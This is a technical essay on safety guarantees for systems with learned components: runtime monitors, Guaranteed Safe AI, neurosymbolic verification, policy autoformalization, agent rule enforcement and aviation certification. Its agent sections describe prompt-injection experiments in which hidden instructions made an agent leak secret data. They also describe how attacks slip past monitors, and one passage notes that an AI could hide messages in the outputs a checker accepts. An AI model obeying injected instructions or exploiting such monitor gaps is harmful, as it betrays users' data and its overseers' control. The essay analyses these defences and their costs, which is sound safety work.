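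The proof about the monitor does not cover this, because its specification includes only the obstacle ahead. Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring two or three checks in a row to indicate danger, but at 20 m/s the car travels another 2 m during each extra check, and they have to include that in the stopping distance.

The designers of the F-16 system ranked its requirements: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, then avoid collisions. A system that sometimes pulled up during normal low flying would be dangerous in itself, and pilots would switch it off.

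In the hospital, false interventions take up pharmacists' time. If the hospital gives 200,000 doses a year and the monitor wrongly stops 1% of them, pharmacists have about five extra cases a day. At 10%, they have about 55, and they will probably start approving them without much thought. The fallback would then no longer provide the protection that the safety argument depends on. A fixed ceiling should cause few false alarms, but a monitor designed to enforce good dosing in general might cause many.

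### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose using guarantees of this kind for advanced AI systems in general. Their approach has three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or some other quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

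In the braking example, the world model is the delay and the braking rate, the specification is that the car does not reach the obstacle, and the verifier only does arithmetic. Wing, whose formula E, M ⊨ P has the same parts, co-wrote the paper.

The guarantee can be a proof that covers every input, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes reliable with enough computation. The requirement for the world model is stricter, because the model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, overestimate the effects it can't describe exactly.

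Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't give enough confidence in highly capable systems. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that a better theoretical understanding later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the use of models in engineering, but the lower figure is an observed failure rate, not one proved from a model of the world.

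The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, has a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the programme's funding as open and describes teams working on formal verification, probabilistic programming, category theory (a branch of abstract mathematics) and the programme's social side. The agency is still investing in the tools, but the list isn't evidence that anyone has built a guaranteed safe system for a difficult real-world task.

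### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Andrew Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check it for internal faults, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. If that is right, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

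Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes a similar point about the three components. Someone with a proof relative to a world model still has to show that the model matches reality, so "you've just moved [the problem] around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

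*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model in which a temperature stays below 50 degrees may be correct even though it doesn't predict the exact temperature. Such a model also doesn't need complete information about the starting conditions, which answers another of Dickson's objections. In the braking example, "at least 3 m/s²" is true on both dry and wet roads. But it is false on ice, and the engineers will include ice only if they think of it. A cautious model protects against known uncertainty but makes the car slower, and it doesn't protect against dangers that its writers left out.

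The reply's second safeguard is a runtime monitor that compares the world with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious mode when they differ. This helps if the difference appears early enough. If the first sign of a wet road comes when the car brakes at 50 m, the monitor will detect that the car is slowing at 3 m/s² instead of 5, but by then the car has no better fallback. The engineers would need a way to measure the road's grip before the car depended on it.

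The disagreement is sharpest over biology. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed machines that synthesise DNA only after proving it safe. Hatfield-Dodds thought this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson argued that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect someone requires simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, researchers managed to simulate a single, unusually simple cell for twenty minutes of its life.

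The reply proposes a much narrower check. Engineers would compare every protein that a virus's genes encode with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the DNA if any pair might let the virus enter a cell. This would cause false interventions of its own by blocking some useful gene therapies. The check is far more plausible than simulating a body, though according to the reply the full scheme is beyond current capabilities. It also covers only harm from a virus entering cells, and Dickson had mentioned that someone could instead insert the DNA directly into human cells with gene-editing tools.

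A comment published with Dickson's essay suggests narrowing the goal further, to machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, a program can enforce it exactly, but the proof no longer covers dangerous sequences that aren't on the list.

### Which systems could have such guarantees?

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for formal verification. This is a good objection to proofs about the weights, but it doesn't apply to systems that check each output, such as the braking monitor, which engineers built without having to look inside the learned controller.

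A different weakness of output checking is that the proposer can choose any output the checker accepts. If the hospital allows whole-milligram doses from 0 to 100, the network can pick any of 101 values for a patient near the ceiling, including the worst one. A capable and hostile AI system could even hide a message in its choices. One remedy proposed in the reply to the critics is to require a proof that the accepted answer is the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. This could work for some mathematical problems, but few practical tasks have a single correct answer.

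The reply suggests using the approach for electricity grids, supply chains and critical software, where people understand the system well. It doesn't recommend the approach for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally, and it doesn't claim to control an advanced AI system's goals. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits as well as practical ones. Choosing narrow tasks avoids some of these limits but doesn't remove them.

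Hatfield-Dodds expects such restrictions to make the approach uncompetitive. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but he doubts that explicit programs will outperform machine learning at the tasks it does best. He also doesn't think keeping AI systems as mere tools will work for long, since anyone can put a tool in a loop that repeatedly asks it for the best next action and carries out its answers. The proposer-and-checker arrangement partly avoids the competitiveness problem because it keeps the learned component. But the checker doesn't stop people from running the same component without it.

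Both sides expected AI to become much better at finding proofs. The reply cited a rise from 26% to 63% in one year on a benchmark of mathematics problems, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since gone far beyond that. Dickson had already conceded this point and argued that modelling and specification were harder. Experience with Lean supports him so far, since a computer can check 17 million lines in half an hour, but a person still has to read 5,600 lines of definitions. The reply expresses hope that AI assistants will help people write world models and find gaps in them. That might speed up the work a great deal, but the people who approve a model would still have to understand it.

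The hospital's check of a dose against a fixed ceiling needs almost no model of the patient. A monitor that limits the amount of the drug in the body needs a model of how much remains when the next dose is due. The earlier patient, who takes 100 mg each time and keeps half of the drug between doses, never has more than 200 mg in the body. In a patient who takes the same doses but keeps three quarters, the amount approaches 400 mg. If a monitor with a limit of 250 mg assumes one half for everyone, it will approve every dose for both patients, but its proof that the amount stays within the limit will hold only for the first.

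## Systems in which learning supplies the rules or their inputs

In the hospital's dosing system, the network proposes a dose and a fixed rule can overrule it. In many other hybrid systems, learning may supply the facts that the rules apply to, or even the rules themselves, and a proof about the rules then guarantees less about the system than it seems to. Calling the whole system "rule-based" or "learned" hides this difference. It is more useful to ask where the system uses learning and whether anything can overrule the learned part.

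Systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols are called *neurosymbolic*. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of classifying them, but the classes don't correspond to what engineers can prove. Under one scheme, a learned agent with a shield counts as "learning for reasoning" if the shield replaces unsafe actions after the agent chooses them, "learning-reasoning" if the agent also gets feedback about the replacement, and "reasoning for learning" if the shield removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. The safety proof is much the same in all three cases, because the shield always determines which actions reach the world.

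### Learned guidance for a search

A learned part can do the least harm inside a search whose steps are all sound. Suppose a verifier has divided a network's possible inputs into a million cases and must show that the network never exceeds the dose ceiling in any of them. A learned program picks which case to check next. If one case contains a counterexample and each check takes a millisecond, the verifier finds it almost at once with the best order and after about seventeen minutes with the worst. Poor choices slow the verifier but can't make it accept a false property, because the learned program never decides whether a case is safe.

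A verifier can become unsound if its learned guide discards cases. Renkhoff and colleagues describe the learned part of such systems as narrowing the search, which could mean examining promising cases first or leaving the others out. If the guide leaves out 1% of a million cases, any counterexample the verifier finds is still genuine. But if it finds none, it cannot soundly report that the property is true, because 10,000 cases remain unexamined. Leaving out candidates does not make a search for a mathematical proof unsound, because a proof checker accepts only a complete proof. Engineers therefore need to know whether they are relying on the system to find an example or to show that none exists.

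One of the classification schemes lists AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, as an example of a symbolic problem solver with a learned subroutine. Its search follows the rules of Go exactly, so every move it makes is legal. But the learned subroutine, a neural network, estimates who is winning, and no other part of the program proves that a move is good. The guarantee therefore covers only the legality of moves, which the fixed part of the program checks.

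### Learned perception feeding explicit rules

Suppose engineers prove that a self-driving car obeys the rule "never proceed if a pedestrian is present". The program that applies the rule receives only D, a true-or-false value from a learned detector, so the engineers have proved "never proceed if D is true". They wanted a guarantee about P, whether a pedestrian is present. P and D correspond to Ladkin's touchdown and sensed touchdown, and here they differ at a measurable rate.

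If the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000, the rule fails to stop the car for 1 pedestrian in 10,000, however good the proof is. A fleet that encounters a million pedestrians a day would have about 100 such failures, though not all would end in a collision.

The engineers can add a second detector and stop the car if either one reports a pedestrian. Let p be the probability that each detector misses a pedestrian, and let β be the share of its misses that both detectors have in common. If the remaining misses are independent, the probability that both detectors miss is

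βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p at 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| Share of misses in common | Both detectors miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 pedestrian in 100 million |
| 1% | About 1 in a million |
| 10% | About 1 in 100,000 |
| All, as with identical copies | 1 in 10,000 |

If 1% of each detector's misses have a shared cause, the pair fails about a hundred times as often as it would if the detectors were independent. Those shared misses account for 99% of the pair's failures, so adding a third detector with the same blind spot would leave the failure rate at about 1 in a million.

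Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, cite experience from the nuclear industry, where the main concern about joint failures is software faults shared by identical copies. The established defence is to use different designs. But Grosvenor and colleagues also mention that a vision system trained on summer images may behave differently once the leaves change colour. Two detectors of different design could therefore both get worse in October if they learned from the same summer photographs. A camera and a radar would probably share fewer misses than two cameras.

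Engineers have to test the two detectors together to find out how often both fail, as they do with separately written versions of a program. Showing that both miss the same pedestrian no more than once in a million would take about three million pedestrians with no joint miss. A vehicle that stops when either detector reports a pedestrian also stops for the false alarms of both.

Luckcuck recommends using symbolic methods for high-level decisions, confining learned components to tasks such as vision, and designing the system so that their failures don't spread. This is good advice because it leaves fewer parts that are hard to check, and the proof about the car does rule out accidents in which the detector reports a pedestrian and the car drives on. But a design can contain a failure only if another component can detect it. If the detector is the car's only source of information about pedestrians,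 the proven rule won't stop the car for a pedestrian the detector misses.

The hospital would have the same problem if it used a learned program to read patients' weights from scanned notes. If the program reads 30 kg as 80 kg, the ceiling rule will approve an adult's dose for a child. Comparing the reading with the patient's age and last recorded weight would catch many such errors, because those facts come from other sources.

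### Language models that translate policies into rules

A hospital could also have a language model translate its written prescribing policy into logical rules, which an ordinary program then enforces. People can read these rules and prove properties of them, as they could with the diagnostic rules that Pearce's algorithm learned. But they can't prove that the rules mean the same as the policy.

Suppose the policy is "Children under 12 may have the drug only if a pharmacist approves." Let C mean that the patient is under 12, G that the patient gets the drug, and A that a pharmacist has approved it. The correct rule is (C ∧ G) → A. A careless translation is (C ∧ A) → G, which requires every approved child to get the drug and allows unapproved children to get it too. A program called a solver can compare two formulas by searching for a case in which one is true and the other false. One such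 case is a child who gets the drug without approval. But the hospital has only the English sentence, so it has no correct formula to compare the translation with.

In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) use a large hand-written grammar of English to check the model's translation. Their program derives the logical readings that the grammar allows, and a solver checks whether the translation is equivalent to any of them. A sentence may have several readings. For example, "A pharmacist must approve every dose" can mean that each dose needs approval from some pharmacist, or that one pharmacist has to approve them all.

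Clark and Katz tested translations by three small language models. Between 66% and 74% of the translations matched the reference formula on three standard sets of sentences, but only 23.1% did on a set of longer sentences. Of the 3,000 translations of long sentences, 1,288 were malformed, which a computer can detect immediately. The more dangerous errors were among the roughly 1,020 that were well formed but did not match the reference, because an enforcement program would have run them without reporting a fault. Clark and Katz chose small models because they were cheap to run, so the best models of 2026 would presumably do better.

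When Clark and Katz let only certified translations through to a reasoning program, all its answers were correct. Without the check, the best single model on each of the three question sets was correct on 87% to 99% of the questions it could process. However, the checked system answered only 25.5%, 56.7% and 70.2% of the questions in the three sets, because one uncertified sentence blocked the whole problem. The check can also accept a reading that no speaker would intend. For sentences of the form "Some patients do not need the drug", the grammar allowed the reading "No patients need the drug".

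Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested two larger models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on 227 traffic and wildlife rules from Texas law. They had no reference formulas, so they used a round trip:

1. The model translates the rule into logic.
2. It translates the logic back into English without seeing the original.
3. It translates that English into logic again.
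4. A solver checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent.

The two versions agreed for 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. After repairs, the best combination reached 94.7%. Versions that agree can still be wrong, because if the model drops an exception in the first step, the new English version lacks it too, and both logical versions then leave it out. A separate program that compares the meanings of sentences flagged about 16% of the rules that passed as having drifted from the original. That program also makes mistakes, so the figure is a rough guide.

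The rules that were hard to repair often had exceptions, nested conditions, or numerical limits that depend on another quantity, as the hospital's ceiling depends on the patient's weight. The models often dropped such dependencies, which in a hospital could leave infants and adults with the same ceiling. Amrollahi and colleagues advise against using these translations in medical devices or safety cases unless an expert in formal methods has independently reviewed them.

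Even a high success rate leaves errors in a large policy. According to All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026), Amazon sells a service that lets customers check a model's answers by automated reasoning and "can verify accuracy by up to 99%". This is Amazon's own best-case figure. If a model translated each of three hundred dosing rules with 99% accuracy, the hospital should expect three wrong rules. If the errors were independent, the chance of having none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

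### Who checks the translation?

Some checks need no reference formula. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a fixed program to test whether generated rules have valid syntax, use the permitted vocabulary, and avoid contradicting one another. The mistaken rule about children would pass all of these tests. Such tests also don't reveal what is missing, and *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) reports known gaps in some of its own translated policies. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule has a requirement that justifies it.

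In the end, a person has to compare the rules with the policy, and people find this hard even when the rules are explicit. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) built a tool to help people review policies that determine who may use which cloud resources. The tool derives an exact description of the requests a policy allows and has a language model simplify it. If the simplified version differs too much from the exact one, the tool shows the exact one instead. With this help, people's accuracy in reviewing policy changes rose from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of the task.

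Translation has one large advantage over perception because it can happen once, before anyone uses the system. A reviewer can correct a wrong rule for every future patient, whereas a detector has to classify each pedestrian separately. The hospital loses this advantage if the model also has to turn each doctor's notes into the terms of the rules, because it can then make a new error for every patient.

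A model may also explain the result to the user. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) keeps the translation and the solver's proof fixed and finds that the model's explanation is still vulnerable. If the solver finds a dose forbidden but the model reports it as allowed, the proof has not helped the patient. The hospital can avoid this by displaying the solver's verdict directly.

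When a language model writes both a program and its specification, as in the example of sorting patients by age, someone has to check the specification just as they would check translated rules.

### Written rules that a learned model carries out

People can also write rules in English and give them to a language model, either in its prompt or in a document used for training. Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave, and uses it to train them. Anyone can read such a document, argue with it and look for contradictions. But the document influences the model's behaviour only by changing its weights during training or by being part of its input, so a proof that the document forbids an action doesn't show that the model will never take it.

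Engineers could fix an ambiguous expert-system interpreter by specifying how it chose between rules, but no one can do this for a language model, which may follow a rule in a thousand conversations and break it in the next.

Palumbo and colleagues compared stating rules in an agent's prompt with enforcing them through a separate program. They gave the agent an email tool and access to files with different levels of secrecy, and asked it to summarise an outside document that contained hidden instructions to leak secret data. Attackers plant such text, called a *prompt injection*, so that a model will treat it as a command. The agent's prompt told it not to leak data, but it did so in all five trials. When the program enforced the rules, the agent leaked nothing in five trials and still completed its legitimate task every time.

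In another experiment, a group of agents needed a supervisor's approval before consulting a database of drug labels. When only their prompts stated this requirement, they made 40 unauthorised requests over fifteen trials, with at least one in every trial. When the requirement was enforced, there were no unauthorised requests. The agents reached correct conclusions in all fifteen trials under each condition.

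Five trials without a leak are weak evidence, since the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 45%. Trials are the only evidence that the written rules work, but the enforced rules don't depend on them, because the program blocks a forbidden email whatever the model outputs.

That evidence can still be good. On AgentDojo, a standard set of office tasks and attacks, repeating the user's request after each batch of retrieved text cut successful attacks from 25.2% to 14.1%. Newer models need less help. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in a related test with no enforcement. If future attacks resembled these, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.3%. But attackers adapt, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that large-scale adaptive testing has found successful attacks on every leading model it covered.

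### Enforced rules for agents

CaMeL, a design from 2025, restricts what a prompt injection can achieve even if a model believes it. It works in three steps:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to use and in what order.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted material such as emails and web pages and extracts the information the program needs.
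3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks permission rules before each use of a tool.

Suppose a doctor asks the agent to read a laboratory report and book a follow-up if the patient's potassium is high. The program has two branches, one with a booking and one without. A forged report could cause an unnecessary booking, but it couldn't make the agent send the patient's file to a stranger, because the program contains no such step. The interpreter enforces that limit, but it is only likely, not guaranteed, that the planning model interpreted the request correctly and that the second model read the potassium level correctly.

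Palumbo and colleagues enforce rules without changing how the agent plans. Their monitor records which events may have influenced each action. One of its rules, in slightly simplified form, is

Block(a) if SendsOutside(a) ∧ Untrusted(a) ∧ Secret(a).

An action counts as untrusted if it depends on untrusted text, directly or through a chain of earlier events, and as secret if it depends on secret data in the same way. If an agent reads a supplier's document, then a secret file, and then tries to email someone outside the organisation, the monitor blocks the email. The monitor would allow the email if the agent had never opened the secret file.

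The guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the monitor's records are accurate. In the AgentDojo tests, the few attacks that still took effect concerned the agent's final written reply, which did not pass through the monitor. The accuracy of the records can also depend on interpretation. To apply an airline's cancellation rule, the monitor has to extract the customer's reason for cancelling from the conversation. If it gets the reason wrong, it will correctly enforce the rule on false information, as the car does when its detector misses a pedestrian.

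### What enforcement costs

Tracking influence can block much useful work. Anything that touches sensitive data is labeled sensitive, and so is everything it touches later, a problem known as *label creep*. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated thousands of tasks with different arrangements of agents. Giving agents more direct connections and keeping sensitive tools together reduced the spread, but even the ideal arrangement didn't prevent it. The simulation shows how labels spread under strict rules, but it contained no language models and doesn't measure how often real tasks fail.

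*SPA* (2026) measured task failures directly. Its agents plan before they read untrusted text, which alone kept successful attacks to four in 949. Adding information-flow rules stopped those four but cut task success from 53.0% to 29.0%. About half of the trials ended because the plan used untrusted data where the rules required trusted data. *Bounded Agents* (2026) limits which permissions one agent can pass to another, with a smaller loss of task success.

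| Enforced rules | Change in task success |
|---|---|
| Strict information-flow rules, Palumbo and colleagues | 83.7% to 33.2% |
| Rules about the source of each action and its details, Palumbo and colleagues | 83.7% to 62.5% |
| Information-flow rules, *SPA* | 53.0% to 29.0% |
| CaMeL on every agent, average of five models, Peters-Gill and colleagues | Down 21.6 points |
| CaMeL on every agent, average of the two strongest models, Peters-Gill and colleagues | Down 13.4 points |
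| Limits on delegated permissions, *Bounded Agents* | Down 8.6 to 13.9 points |
| Airline customer-service rules, Palumbo and colleagues | 74.7% to 81.5% |

The rows are not a ranking, because the studies used different tasks and models. The first two rows can be compared fairly because only the rules changed. The strict rules forbid any consequential action once the agent has seen untrusted text. The more detailed rules check whether the user asked for the action and where its details came from. Both kept successful attacks below 1%, but agents completed nearly twice as many tasks under the detailed rules.

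In the airline tasks, enforcement improved the results. The agent had to follow the airline's policy to succeed, and when the monitor blocked a mistake, the agent received the reason and could try again. *APPA* (2026) also helps agents continue a task after a blocked action. It reports task success of 64.2% to 91% and no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs.

Enforced rules can also be too coarse. In tests of *Bounded Agents*, 18 attacks succeeded despite enforcement, and in 14 of them the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user. If a user asks an agent to change a scheduled payment, a rule that allows changes to scheduled payments will also allow the attacker's change. A stricter rule could name the payee and the amount, but someone would have to supply them for each request.

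Combining protected agents does not necessarily produce a protected system either. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which each agent used CaMeL. Text that one agent treated as untrusted could end up inside a message to another agent, which treated the whole message as instructions. They proved that practically any hierarchy of such agents has this weakness if it reads untrusted data. To fix it, they sent data and instructions through separate channels and had the interpreter keep them apart. On average across five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with separate channels. Separating the channels lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

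### GURU and the division of authority

The design of GURU, an engineering and operations system from the company MSBAI, centers on which component makes the final decision. Grosvenor and colleagues write that learned and symbolic parts "are not blended into a single decision; they are given different authority". Learned components propose and rank actions. A rules engine checks each consequential action against hard limits and can veto it. A validated physical simulation or another established algorithm then makes the decision. Language models only translate requests into structured records and help people review evidence.

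Grosvenor and colleagues removed components from an earlier version that generated grids for simulating airflow around aircraft, and measured how well the grids captured the thin layer of air next to the surface. Removing the symbolic constraints lowered the score from 98% to 85%. Removing one learned component lowered it by 23 points and removing another lowered it by 18, so the learned parts contributed more to grid quality than the rules did. These results are evidence that the combination works well, but they don't measure safety. The safety argument depends on the veto and the final check. For nuclear reactors, the most demanding application, several of the integrated mechanisms are still research targets.

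The design suits problems that have a trusted reference. Physicists can predict orbits from equations, so a system can use a simulation to override a network's prediction about whether satellites will collide. No known equation determines whether an image contains a pedestrian. Even for satellites, the simulation needs correct measurements of their positions.

GURU's translation step has the same weakness as the hospital's. Its records include units and permitted ranges, so the rules engine can reject an impossible speed. But if an engineer asks for a simulation at Mach 5 and the language model writes Mach 4, both values are valid, and the simulation will get the physics right but use the wrong speed. A person who reviews the record could catch the error, which is a good reason to keep requests short and readable.

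### Does a neurosymbolic design bring guarantees?

*Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a report from the New Lines Institute think tank, argues that machine learning needs "guarantees on performance" before it can succeed in safety-critical work. It recommends that the US government coordinate $1.5 billion of investment in neurosymbolic AI for such uses over five years. The research may well be worth funding, but a neurosymbolic design doesn't provide guarantees by itself. The term covers systems whose rules can override the network as well as systems whose rules only act on whatever the network outputs.

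In some designs, the rules are not kept as a separate part. In their survey, Renkhoff and colleagues describe two such categories: in one, developers use symbolic rules to train a network, and in the other, they turn rules into templates for its structure. After that, the rules exist only as an influence on the weights, and nothing outside the network enforces them. They conclude that existing methods are partly sufficient for checking the symbolic and learned parts separately, but that some combinations need new methods.

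What a good neurosymbolic design can do is reduce the amount that engineers have to take on trust. Suppose they have proved that the rules are safe whenever their inputs are correct, and a decision depends on k learned inputs. If input i is wrong with probability at most εᵢ, the probability of an unsafe decision is at most

ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ.

The bound holds even if the errors are correlated. With five inputs, each wrong at most once in 10,000 decisions, the system makes an unsafe decision at most once in 2,000. The engineers can then focus their testing on five narrow questions, such as whether the detector sees pedestrians, instead of on everything the car might do. That is an advantage over a single network that turns camera images directly into steering, which has no proven part to build on.

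But the bound is only as accurate as the estimated error rates, which come from testing and are reliable only if the test cases resemble those in use. It also requires a complete list of learned inputs. If the hospital's engineers count the network that proposes doses but forget the program that reads weights from scanned notes, they omit the one component whose errors can let an unsafe dose past the ceiling.

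## Building a safety case for a learned component

Regulators have to judge whether a system is safe enough from the developer's proofs, test results and monitor designs. Developers usually connect this evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe a safety case as a hierarchy of claims. The top claim is about the whole system, for example that the hospital's dosing system will cause at most one serious overdose in ten million doses. An argument derives that claim from narrower ones, and those from still narrower ones, down to claims supported directly by evidence such as a proof or a set of tests.

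Reviewers then look for *defeaters*, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false despite its evidence, such as a weight recorded in pounds instead of kilograms. An argument can also fail even when all its supporting claims are true. For example, a ceiling on each dose doesn't rule out an overdose from two doses within an hour.

### A runway detector with a monitor

Suppose an aircraft has a camera and a neural network that finds the runway in each picture and estimates how far the aircraft is left or right of the centreline. The crew follow this guidance down to a height of 60 m, where they must either see the runway themselves or climb away. The main danger is guidance that looks normal but is badly wrong, perhaps because the network has mistaken a parallel taxiway for the runway. The developers want to claim that the guidance is never more than 20 m off without a warning.

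They add a monitor that compares the network's estimate, c, with a second estimate, s, which conventional software calculates from satellite navigation and a surveyed map of the runway. If c and s differ by more than 12 m, the monitor withdraws the guidance and the crew climb away. Let p be the aircraft's true position, and assume that s is always within 8 m of it. For any guidance that the monitor accepts,

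|c − p| ≤ |c − s| + |s − p| ≤ 12 + 8 = 20 m.

As with the hospital's dose check, the proof holds regardless of how the network works. If the network picks a taxiway 150 m from the runway, c and s differ by at least 142 m and the monitor withdraws the guidance. The developers chose a limit of 12 m because the network is usually within 4 m of the true value. When nothing is wrong, c and s can therefore differ by up to 4 + 8 = 12 m, and a stricter limit would cause false alarms.

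The safety case needs several other claims:

| Claim | What it rests on | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| An error of 20 m leaves the crew able to land or climb away safely | Hazard analysis and flight tests | A gust pushes the aircraft further sideways |
| If s is within 8 m of the truth, accepted guidance is within 20 m | Proof | The camera is slow, so c and s describe different moments |
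| The installed monitor makes the comparison correctly | Proof and conventional software checks | A fault in the compiler or processor |
| s is within 8 m of the truth | Assumption about the environment, supported by navigation records | Jamming, or an error in the runway survey |
| The network is within 4 m on at least 99% of approaches | Testing | Snow, low sun, or an unfamiliar kind of runway |
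| The crew can climb away whenever the guidance disappears | Assumption about the aircraft and its surroundings | An engine has failed |

The monitor greatly reduces the testing needed. The developers only have to show that the crew will rarely lose the guidance, and about 300 approaches without an error over 4 m support the 99% claim. Without a monitor, and with a target of one dangerous error in ten million approaches, they would need about 30 million.

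The aircraft uses the network because it is usually more accurate than the navigation estimate, and a disagreement between the two can reveal a navigation fault. However, the navigation estimate by itself has a better guarantee, 8 m instead of 20 m. Because the guarantee comes from the navigation, this design would not work for a task that has no good independent measurement.

The assumptions deserve at least as much attention as the proofs. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify its software against the safety requirements. They attribute all the failures to requirements that omitted a hazard or didn't deal with it adequately. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose developers had not dealt with the chance that one faulty sensor would make the flight software push the nose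 down. They also criticise the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal for covering only three of the eight steps in conventional safety engineering. The proposal doesn't explicitly include searching for hazards, checking that the requirements cover them, or making a safety case.

### What conventional certification demands

DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, has five levels of rigour, from level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to level E for software whose failure would not affect safety. *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a NASA analysis by Goodloe, explains that certifiers of conventional software rely heavily on tracing it to requirements and on being able to predict its behaviour. Testers also have to show that the software does its intended job and nothing else.

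For the most critical software, the tests must achieve *modified condition/decision coverage*. Every condition in a decision has to take both values, and the tests have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The A320's spoiler logic, (C_L ∧ C_R) ∨ (W_L ∧ W_R), has four conditions and sixteen possible combinations, but five tests are enough:

| C_L | C_R | W_L | W_R | May the spoilers extend? |
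|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | True | Yes |
| False | True | False | True | No |
| True | False | False | True | No |
| False | True | True | True | Yes |
| False | True | True | False | No |

Between the top two rows, only the condition C_L changes, and the outcome changes with it, so C_L alone can affect the outcome. Other pairs of rows show the same for the other three conditions. If a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" between C_L and C_R, the second test would have exposed the mistake.

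Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that structural coverage, like tracing, loses its meaning for a trained network, where a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

Other demands still make sense for learned components. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aerospace companies, point out that the outputs of a trained network are "neither random nor unpredictable". The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" systems, whose weights no longer change, from "learning" systems, which continue to adapt in flight, and will focus its first approvals on learned ones. Aircraft software must also stay within fixed limits on memory and time. A simple network probably meets this demand more easily than an expert system, because it performs the same number of operations for every input, while an expert system may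 follow a short or long chain of rules.

To show that a network does nothing unintended, testers need what Goodloe calls an *actionable specification*, a requirement that developers can refine into a precise relation between inputs and outputs. Collision-avoidance systems such as ACAS Xu have one, but programs that recognise birds or pedestrians do not. Goodloe concludes that developers can adapt established methods to learned systems with actionable specifications and should concentrate on building such systems. For perception, NASA is supporting research into mathematical features of the training data that a network ought to preserve, but this is still basic research.

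The FAA's first steps are consistent with this advice. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. The pilot always makes the decision, so the function is only level D. Collins described the network's operating conditions, training data and test results to the FAA, and the two agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. Testers could presumably check the network against the algorithm it replaces, as with ACAS Xu and its table. The agreement is a useful precedent for low-risk functions, but it doesn't show that the same evidence would be enough for a function that could cause a crash.

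### Why Bloomfield and Rushby rely on the architecture

Testing alone can't establish that an airliner will have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby explain how regulators can reasonably approve an airliner anyway:

1. The developers understand the software well enough to be, say, 95% confident that it contains no dangerous faults at all.
2. With this prior confidence, a method called *conservative Bayesian inference* lets n hours of failure-free testing support a prediction of about 10n more, instead of even odds of another n.
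3. Few aircraft of a new type fly in the first year, so the regulator initially needs confidence in only about 100,000 hours. This takes 10,000 hours of testing, or about six weeks with ten copies of the system.
4. The first year's flights then support a prediction for the larger fleet in the second year, and so on.

For machine learning, the difficulty is the initial confidence, which Bloomfield and Rushby think requires near-complete understanding of how a critical component works. Developers of a neural network can't explain why it should work in every case, so they may not be entitled to the factor of ten.

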